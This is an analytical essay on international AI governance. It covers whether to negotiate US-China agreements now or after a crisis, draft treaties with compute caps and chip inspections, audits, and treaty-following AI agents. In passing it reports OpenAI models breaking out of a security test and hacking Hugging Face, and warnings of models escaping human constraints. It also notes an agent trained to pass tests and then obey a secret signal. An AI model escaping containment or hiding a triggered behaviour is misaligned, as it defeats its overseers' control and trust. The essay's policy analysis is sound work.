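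The pact would be harder to defend if it made repression easier. Since 2019 the United States has restricted sales of American technology to the Chinese camera maker Hikvision over its role in Xinjiang, and China might make lifting such restrictions a condition of joining. The ban on helping to make biological weapons could also require developers to record who asks their models about dangerous subjects, and a government could search those records for dissidents.

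Negotiators could try to add protection for rights, as Western governments did in the Helsinki Final Act, but in the 1970s one side wanted those promises. Today China does not want outside scrutiny, and the United States refuses even to attend the UN's review of its own human rights record. Allies could ask for a rights clause, but Britain's experience in June suggests that their request would carry little weight.

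Risse's proposal for an international ban on exporting AI for mass surveillance is narrower and perhaps more realistic, because exports leave contracts and equipment that other governments can find. Risse cites a 2019 study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as finding Chinese surveillance AI in at least 75 countries, but the study's count included technology from any supplier. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32, so both governments would have to give up business. Even if both agreed, the ban would protect people in Islamabad much better than people in Xinjiang, because the Chinese government buys its cameras from domestic companies.

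## Should states negotiate AI agreements now, or prepare for a crisis?

Governments could try to agree on limits before the most dangerous AI systems exist, or they could prepare proposals and wait for an event that makes them willing to agree. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that they should prepare and wait, because preventive international governance of AI is nearly impossible in Leicht's view. The argument has three premises and predates the events of 2026, which have weakened one premise considerably, another partly, and the third hardly at all.

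### The case for waiting

Leicht's first premise is that no major power has a reason to offer terms the others could accept. The United States can deal with most of its AI problems through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries. Any country that backed a Chinese proposal would risk losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have no leverage over the two leaders and know less about the technology.

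The second premise is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. When the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for access to chips, India and the European Union should have fought hard over their places if they understood what was at stake, but Leicht saw little sign that they had fought.

The third is that AI changes faster than diplomats can write treaties. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened earlier compromises and almost let the law fail. Leicht expects the same to happen in any negotiation that starts with deepfakes and ends up covering weapons.

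Leicht concludes that agreements will be narrow and will follow a shock, such as a major AI-assisted cyberattack or a race that has become too expensive, as the naval arms race had before the Washington Naval Treaty. Experts should therefore write short proposals now, in the language of the officials who would use them, and make each part usable on its own. They should also brief governments that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, so that they learn about AI before the emergency.

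### What Washington and Beijing want from each other

During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. American officials had proposed an alert system before the visit, and no American law can make a Chinese developer report that it has lost control of a model. The proposal is evidence against Leicht's claim that the United States wants nothing on AI from anyone else.

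At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to the blogger jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement is much broader than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). China's own record of the meeting is short.

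The first premise is therefore weaker for small arrangements between the two powers, but it still holds for anything resembling an international regulator. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the repeated game described earlier, restraint lasts only if each side can detect cheating fairly soon and neither expects to win a lasting lead. US and Chinese officials may doubt that either condition holds.

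### More governments now take AI seriously

The second premise looks weakest. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations, possibly threatening human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

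The essay may express only the journal's view. But China's AI safety framework, revised in September, also names loss of control as a risk, according to an interview by Zhang (2026), *If AI has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?*

In the United States, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. The executives also have commercial interests, and Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks people should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American companies.

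In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were already more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. But the survey measured how people felt about AI, and worried voters may still want their country to stay ahead of China.

Governments have the same mixed motives. One that expects AI to decide the balance of power has more reason both to fear it and to race to develop it. *Qiushi* does not call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Trump has resisted the executives' proposals. Leicht was probably wrong about how long governments would keep underrating AI, but although they now pay more attention to it, they are not yet willing to accept limits.

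### Can a treaty keep up?

Events have mostly supported the third premise. In September 2025 a group that included Nobel laureates and AI developers called for an international agreement on "red lines" to be in operation, with enforcement, by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. No such agreement existed in early December 2026. *Qiushi* also makes Leicht's complaint, noting that talks on a single global technical standard often take years.

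In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) argues that law's slowness matters less than people think, because well-chosen words can cover inventions nobody foresaw. Canfil distinguishes general rules, which name a broad category, from vague ones, whose limits are unclear. For example, a park's ban on "vehicles" is general and covers electric scooters, while a ban on "unreasonable noise" is vague, so people will argue about what it covers.

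The two main treaties on chemical weapons illustrate the difference. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is about 350 words long. Its ban on using poisonous gases in war is worded generally, and for five decades governments applied it to new chemicals without amending it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages. States had to amend it formally to cover novichok nerve agents, and the amendment needed the consent of the country that had invented them.

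Canfil also paid 450 national security lawyers to write opinions on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. Canfil varied the treaty's precision, the technology's novelty and whether the client government wanted permission to use it. The lawyers tended to reach the same answer when the treaty's wording was general, even when the technology was unprecedented and their clients' interests differed.

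For AI, this suggests banning systems based on what they do, such as helping people make biological weapons, instead of setting a limit on computing power that would need frequent revision. But governments can break a rule even when lawyers agree that it applies. Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the Geneva Protocol. Inspectors would also find it easier to check a computing limit than a broad description. Good drafting cannot help if governments change what they want from AI during the talks, which was much of Leicht's point.

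### The case for starting now

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that AI executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot".

Their disagreement with Leicht is largely about what the first crisis would be like. Preparing for a crisis makes sense if the crisis frightens governments but leaves them able to act. A cyberattack on a power grid might do that. If the first crisis were humans losing control of a superintelligence, governments might not get a chance to negotiate afterward.

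A serious incident may also change less than Leicht hopes. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as *Qiushi* recounted that month. The American and Chinese leaders agreed on their incident channel two months later. Even if the hack helped bring about that agreement, it only gave the two governments a way to communicate and did not lead to limits on anyone.

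Supporters of treaties also object that pessimists mistake American politics for the world's. They point out that the EU, China, Japan and South Korea have all adopted rules on AI. This shows that governments can regulate their own companies, but that is easier than accepting a limit for a rival's benefit. Supporters add that the Soviet Union and the United States made arms agreements when their relations were worse than those between Washington and Beijing today, but CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. The objection still counts against the claim that nothing can begin without the United States.

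In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose that a coalition of states, scientists and companies start an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would set common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build expertise, and share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall accept that the United States and China will be indispensable later, but do not want them to "hold the entire process hostage at the outset".

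An agency without the United States could not restrain American developers, so Leicht's first premise would still hold. But it could define a serious incident, which the White House has not done, and leaders would need that definition in the first hours of an emergency. The agency might also have to compete with China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which *Qiushi* reports was founded in Shanghai in 2026.

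### Which problem should come first?

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* recommends separate agreements on individual issues, as a middle course between a comprehensive treaty and waiting. These would leave governments less to disagree about, and the paper calls armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, "ripe" for such an agreement.

Chinese thinking favours the opposite approach. A second *Qiushi* article, published on 27 November, recommends starting with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust through practical projects. It leaves autonomous weapons to long-term dialogue. The slow talks on those weapons in Geneva suggest that *Qiushi* is right about which subjects are easier. But two countries could share flood forecasts for years without learning whether either would stop a dangerous training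 run.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from a position between these two. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his sequence of possible agreements. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have rival governments test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that can develop better versions of itself.

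A ban on AI helping people make biological weapons seems the best first subject. Neither government wants terrorists to have such help, so each would gain from the other's compliance and give up little that it values. Autonomous weapons are a worse first subject, even though diplomats understand them better, because both governments would have to give up much more that they value.

### What an American promise is worth

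Under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. The Senate approved the New START arms treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with only 48 votes in favour.

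American law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, reserving it for agreements that need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents make most of the country's binding agreements without that vote, relying either on a law passed by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress or on their own powers. These agreements still bind the United States under international law. A president can also make a non-binding commitment, such as the Iran deal, without anyone's approval.

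US law partly constrains this choice. A statute from 1961 requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, which could include a serious limit on military AI. The statute might not cover limits on private developers, but the government would probably need new legislation to enforce them.

The two-thirds Senate vote makes it harder for the United States to join an agreement than to leave one. Presidents have withdrawn from the ABM and INF treaties without asking the Senate, and Trump is now taking the country out of the climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. When senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to rule. But the legal scholar Julian Nyarko found in 2019 that American promises made as treaties lasted longer than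 those made as executive agreements. This may be partly because the agreements presidents send to the Senate already have wide support.

China should therefore pay less attention to the label the United States gives an AI agreement than to whether Congress has written it into law. If Congress required American developers to test their models, that requirement would remain until Congress repealed it, even if a later president left the agreement. Congress can also try to stop presidents from leaving an agreement. In 2023 it barred them from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new law, though no court has decided whether it had the power to do so.

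### Bargaining in a crisis

Leicht admits that crisis bargaining can produce bad terms, and cites the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, where anger at Germany overrode expert advice. The comparison is imperfect, because the victors took months over the terms and then imposed them on a defeated country, and historians dispute how much the treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy. The lesson for AI may be that if one country's model caused a disaster, the others might care more about punishing that country than about preventing the next accident.

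The United Nations' response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a closer warning. Seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council ordered every state to act against terrorism and its financing, without defining terrorism. Some governments then used broad new terrorism laws against their opponents. After an AI disaster, leaders could just as quickly require developers to monitor everyone who uses a powerful model, and governments could keep that requirement in place long after the emergency.

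Governments have also reached good agreements in haste. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they took only until the end of September to adopt a convention requiring prompt warning of accidents that could affect other countries. They could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on such warnings the year before. The convention was narrow, as Leicht would predict, and governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

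The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The final talks in Moscow took under two weeks, but negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban in 1962. Through years of talks that seemed to be failing, each side had learned what the other would accept, which neither could have learned from proposals that experts wrote on their own.

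This experience favours negotiating now, even if Leicht is right that governments will sign little before a crisis. It also matters who writes the drafts. Leaders in a hurry will use whatever text is available. If only American and Chinese officials have prepared one, it is unlikely to limit surveillance or give poorer countries access to the technology.

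## What could make an AI agreement hold without trust in law?

Several groups have written draft agreements that leaders could use in a crisis. Most are designed for parties that distrust one another and that no court will force to comply. In the repeated game described earlier, such parties keep restraining themselves if they can detect cheating quickly and make the cheater lose more than it gains. The drafts are meant to achieve this by counting chips, giving governments something to lose, or building the rules into AI systems.

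### A ban that relies on counting chips

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI companies are not on course to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people keep using existing AI.

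The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to retrain a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

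These limits are low. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its V3 model, so the ban would cover models already in wide use in 2025. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to put every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored group of this size is therefore of little use for breaking the ban.

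Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The full agreement would come at the end of a staged process that starts with transparency and confidence-building. Chip declarations could also come in steps, with the largest data centres declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 chips in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give governments more time to hide chips.

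Another approach is to start with rules in one country. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal from. The effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work, which nobody has measured well.

### What inspectors could and could not see

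Inspectors can count chips to learn how much computing a country could do, but not what it is using the chips for. Scher and colleagues propose adding cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and spot checks in which inspectors rerun a declared job to see if they get the same result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so limiting a data centre to slow cables could stop it from training a large new model while still letting it run an existing one.

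War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes chips that could use cryptography to report how they are being used. Scher and colleagues expect it would take two to five years to develop such mechanisms to the point where they could resist tampering by a government. Until then, the chips would have to be switched off unless inspectors were on site.

The weakest part of the scheme is its ban on research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues include the ban because better methods could undermine the chip limits. According to an estimate the draft cites, such methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After five years at that rate, 16 H100s could do what about 3,900 do now, and the chip limits would have little effect. Scher and colleagues would check compliance with the ban by interviewing researchers,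 tracking where they work, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to make such monitoring imaginable, but a small team working on a new idea inside a military laboratory could escape notice.

NIPP (2026), an American think tank, objects that China wants AI treaties partly because it intends to cheat. It argues that American companies would more or less obey the rules because domestic law would enforce them, while Communist Party officials would make sure Chinese companies did not. The difference in domestic enforcement is real, whatever China intends. But the Soviet Union, which NIPP cites as a precedent, cheated most on biological weapons, which nobody could inspect, and broadly kept to missile limits that satellites could check. The objection is therefore strong against a research ban and much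 weaker against limits on large data centres.

The draft may also be out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so controlling training was enough. Less than a year later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to pace "automated AI development". If existing models can do the research, inspectors also have to watch what people ask those models to do. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

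### A pause becomes harder to police

Even a pause that starts well may weaken with time, because countries keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that has paused and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need twelve months of secret work to catch up. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have much less time to notice and respond.

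As warning time gets shorter, deterring a secret project takes more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the parties. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Joint commitments to safety research extend the period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has proposed a five-year US-China pause, which is longer than any of these periods.

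The exact months matter little, since Gan assumed the payoffs and costs. The cause of the decline is more useful because negotiators can act on it. Scher and colleagues propose letting the coalition limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, partly so that a country that withdrew could not immediately race ahead. In Gan's model, slower growth in computing would also make the pause last longer.

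### Who decides that a member has cheated?

Under the November 2025 draft, an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China runs the coalition and acts only by consensus. If a member suspects a secret site, the Council can order an inspection with 24 hours' notice, but either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave this power to a council of fifteen, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had seats but no veto, and a majority could order an inspection. Its authors say they are not well versed in international law. The later version is more realistic about what Washington and Beijing would accept, but it reproduces the Security Council's main defect, the veto.

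The defect does less damage here than in the Security Council. Inspectors would already be in the declared data centres, and each power would keep its own spies and satellites. A government that refused an inspection would give its rival good reason to suspect it of cheating and start training again. The agreement between the two leading powers would therefore rest on the threat of a renewed race, and the Council would mostly help them avoid starting one by mistake.

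Other countries would face much more pressure. Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement without special permission. They could also impose sanctions on any outside state that tried to build superintelligence. A country that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision.

### Force and the UN Charter

If those measures fail, the draft permits "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence may launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. It must publish its reasons, stop once the danger has passed, and not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to treat the operation as aggression.

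Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many lawyers think that right also covers an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack, and the feared harm might be months away or never come. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The draft cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but they are better evidence that states carry out such attacks than that the law allows them.

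The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence, so a country that never joined could become a target if it trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3.

The members cannot solve this problem by agreeing among themselves, because a state outside the agreement keeps its full protection against attack, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A member might consent in advance to force on its own territory. For instance, the African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in member states to stop genocide. But lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects when the intervention happens.

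The best defence of the clause is that states may use force anyway. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a prediction that great powers will sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres rather than let the rival reach superintelligence first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single encounter between the United States and China and finds that both choose sabotage, although they would grow most by cooperating. If attacks are likely even without the clause, written conditions might make them rarer and smaller.

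Those conditions would bind the strongest members least, because the Council that reviews each attack cannot condemn one without both American and Chinese votes. Neither power could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so the clause would mainly threaten weaker states. This comes close to rule by law, since the strong states would be giving themselves a permission that the Charter denies to every state.

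Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. The coalition could also leave force to the Security Council, where American and Chinese support would remove two of the five possible vetoes. But Britain, France or Russia could still block action against a determined outsider with smuggled chips. Dropping the clause on force would do very little to weaken the agreement between the United States and China themselves.

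### Access in return for restraint

A gentler design follows the bargain behind nuclear non-proliferation. The countries leading in AI would offer the others models, chips or a share of the profits. In return, the others would promise not to train the most dangerous systems and would let inspectors check that they comply.

*International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* describes a treaty that could provide the inspection half of this bargain. Developers that train models using more than a set amount of computation would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits, so governments would not have to build a large new agency first.

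The bargain holds only while a government gains more from membership than from leaving and developing the dangerous capability alone. Suppose the capability is worth 10 to a government, and the access it gets as a member is worth 4. Leaving would bring it 10 minus the cost of development, so it stays as long as that cost is at least 6. If the cost starts at 50 and falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, it is about 17 after one year and 5.6 after two, at which point the government does better by leaving.

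These numbers are invented, but *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes the same tendency. Once a frontier developer demonstrates a capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce, and steadily more actors find it worth acquiring. An AI version of the non-proliferation bargain would therefore need growing benefits, growing penalties, or limits that only have to last a few years.

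The suppliers' promises are also hard to trust. A government that remembers that the United States cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 will not give up much for access that another country can switch off. Chips on its own soil or downloadable models would be a more convincing offer, but they would also be more useful to a country that later decides to cheat.

This design does little about the race between the United States and China, since the leading countries would keep their lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it with a verification regime and an international monopoly on dangerous development, and conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible.

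### Limits that auditors can check

Governments could also restrict how companies develop AI without stopping progress altogether. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models. They had argued earlier that mutual restraint is rational for both powers.

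One such limit would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the purpose and chip-hours of every job its chips run. Auditors would sort the jobs and publish the totals. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66 per cent of a company's computing to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

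Dean and Larsen say their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with further checks. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company allowed to use 20 per cent for new capabilities could secretly use 26 per cent, nearly a third more than its allowance. An error that large would weaken a slowdown without making it pointless, but it would be too large for a complete ban.

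The United States already has a voluntary version of company audits. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which each company is meant to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)* finds that in its model the accord would not slow the race, because the audits affect how much effort goes into safety but not speed. Companies also do not have to publish the results, so the accord gives Beijing no way to tell whether American companies are complying.

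*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes letting foreign inspectors examine whole laboratories. It argues that if advanced AI had begun to destabilise society, and the United States slowed its own companies and offered China a reciprocal audit, China would have a strong incentive to accept. However, China might prefer to use the American slowdown to catch up. The offer would be more persuasive if the American limits were set to expire unless China replied within a fixed period.

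Inspecting whole laboratories would also expose the secrets each country most wants to keep. War on the Rocks therefore considers a smaller bargain, in which both sides go on developing AI but accept some monitoring so that neither surprises the other. This would not limit either side, but it could show whether American and Chinese inspectors can work in each other's facilities, which both governments would need to know before agreeing to a cap.

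### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. States would use these agents themselves, for example in logistics, intelligence or the armed forces. The idea builds on how companies already train models to follow a written "constitution" or specification.

Suppose a ministry tells its purchasing agent to move 2,000 AI chips to a new site this week, but the treaty requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. The agent checks the order against the treaty, declines to ship the chips, and offers to file the notice instead.

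A numerical limit is easy to apply, but a ban on research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence is much harder. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could use the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, which look to a text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, or that states could write special rules and create a tribunal to settle doubts. If each government trains its own agent, each agent may interpret the treaty in that government's favour. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on answers to several hundred test cases, accepting only agents that give those answers, and adding new cases whenever the tribunal rules.

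The proposal would also interpret the existing rules on state responsibility to cover AI agents, so a state would be legally responsible for what its agents do. A government could not then excuse a breach by blaming its software.

A rival would need to check that the agent really refuses. Testing can show this only in part, because a developer could train an agent to behave well in tests and obey a secret signal later. The rival would also need to check that the government is using the tested agent and not an altered copy. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would reveal any alteration, but the rival would still have to trust the hardware that reports it. That requires the same tamper-resistant hardware that chip monitoring needs and does not yet have.

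Even with perfect hardware, a government could easily evade the treaty by giving the job to a different agent or to a person. The fingerprint proves that an obedient agent is running, but not that it is the only one. To rule out others, inspectors would have to account for every large group of chips in the country, which the superintelligence agreement itself requires.

AI agents that follow treaties would still prevent accidental breaches, and they would make deliberate ones easier to notice. If these agents did much of a government's routine work, officials who wanted to cheat would have to replace them or work around them, and each person involved could become a whistleblower.

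Reciprocity is another difficulty because an agent would have to determine when the other side's breach had released its own country from the treaty. If it kept obeying the text after a breach, only its own country would be restrained, but if it relied on its government to report breaches, a false report could easily mislead it. Someone outside both governments would have to declare the breach, and great powers have rarely given outsiders that authority.

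### If the great powers stay out

Middle powers could try to start work on an agreement without the United States and China. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, concedes that middle powers cannot enforce a pause, but argues that they can bring rivals together and draft standards that neither would propose to the other. It predicts that both sides will adopt these standards because each restraint benefits whoever adopts it, regardless of what rivals do.

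That is true of some measures, such as protecting a model's files from thieves, but not of a cap on training, which hurts a country far more if its rival does not limit its own training. Middle powers can therefore help most with rules that need little enforcement.

They have some leverage. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that they could open their markets only to AI agents that meet agreed standards, and a large enough group of customers might persuade American and Chinese companies to comply everywhere. A few of these countries also control parts of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But the Netherlands and South Korea both depend on American military protection, so it would be very risky for them to use this control against the United States.

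A coalition could more easily test inspection procedures. Canada and the Netherlands, for example, could inspect each other's data centres under a draft treaty and find out how long an inspection takes, how often it raises a false alarm and which secrets it exposes. This would not make frontier models safer at first, but it would give American and Chinese negotiators a tested procedure to copy.

### How the designs compare

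| Design | How soon others might notice cheating | What a cheat would lose | Whose participation it needs | Effect of a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence agreement | Days or weeks for a huge data centre, perhaps never for a small research team | Chip supplies, trade, and its rival's restraint | The United States, China and the chipmaking economies | The leaver keeps its chips and may restart quickly |
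| Access for restraint | Soon for large training runs, later for small ones | Models, chips and other benefits | The main suppliers and most likely developers | The leaver loses new supplies but keeps its knowledge |
| Audited limits on companies | At the next audit | Its rival's restraint, plus any penalties at home | The United States and China | The rival loses its view of the laboratories |
| Treaty-following agents | Quickly with trusted hardware, otherwise perhaps never | Little, unless the treaty adds penalties | At least two states | The leaver installs other agents |
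| Middle-power coalition | Depends on what companies disclose | Sales in members' markets | Several large markets or chip suppliers | The remaining members have less leverage |

Only the superintelligence agreement includes a search for undeclared computing power. The other designs lack one and would all be easier to evade. The superintelligence agreement is also the hardest to negotiate, because Taiwan makes most of the leading chips and China would not accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest a way round this based on Taiwan's nuclear inspections, which international inspectors already carry out under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

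Withdrawal is a weakness in every design. Penalties matter less to a government that has already decided to leave, and inspectors may have to go home just when their reports would be most useful. Physical limits last longer than promises, because a country with few spare chips when it withdraws cannot quickly make more.

### What legal form would still add

Even if an agreement had inspectors and sanctions, a binding treaty would do several things better than an informal understanding. The first is to give inspectors access to data centres. Private companies own most of them, and a US president's promise to Beijing would not oblige those companies to admit anyone. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make private firms comply with it. An AI agreement would need similar legislation.

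A legal text would also help governments tell a breach from a misunderstanding. The draft superintelligence agreement specifies how to count calculations done at different levels of numerical precision, because two honest governments could otherwise count the same training run differently. It gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Without such deadlines, a rival might treat an ordinary delay as a sign of guilt and restart its own programme.

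Sanctions also work better with a legal basis. If a treaty sets out the penalty for an undeclared data centre, third countries can see a chip embargo as enforcement rather than the start of a trade war, and are more likely to join it. The target country then knows what it must do to have the sanctions lifted.

The parties also need to agree on how the restrictions end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it is still unclear what conditions should determine when governments relax limits on AI. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a record, over several years, of making AI systems safe. If the treaty is vague about how to judge this, a government that is tired of the limits can declare the condition met, and one that benefits from them can keep denying it.

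Finally, a treaty can require notice before a member leaves, but six months' notice is much less useful if inspectors must leave on the first day. The treaty should therefore keep inspectors in the data centres and the chips under monitoring until the notice period ends. A government could still expel the inspectors early, but its rivals would then know it was breaking the treaty and could respond months before the notice period ended.
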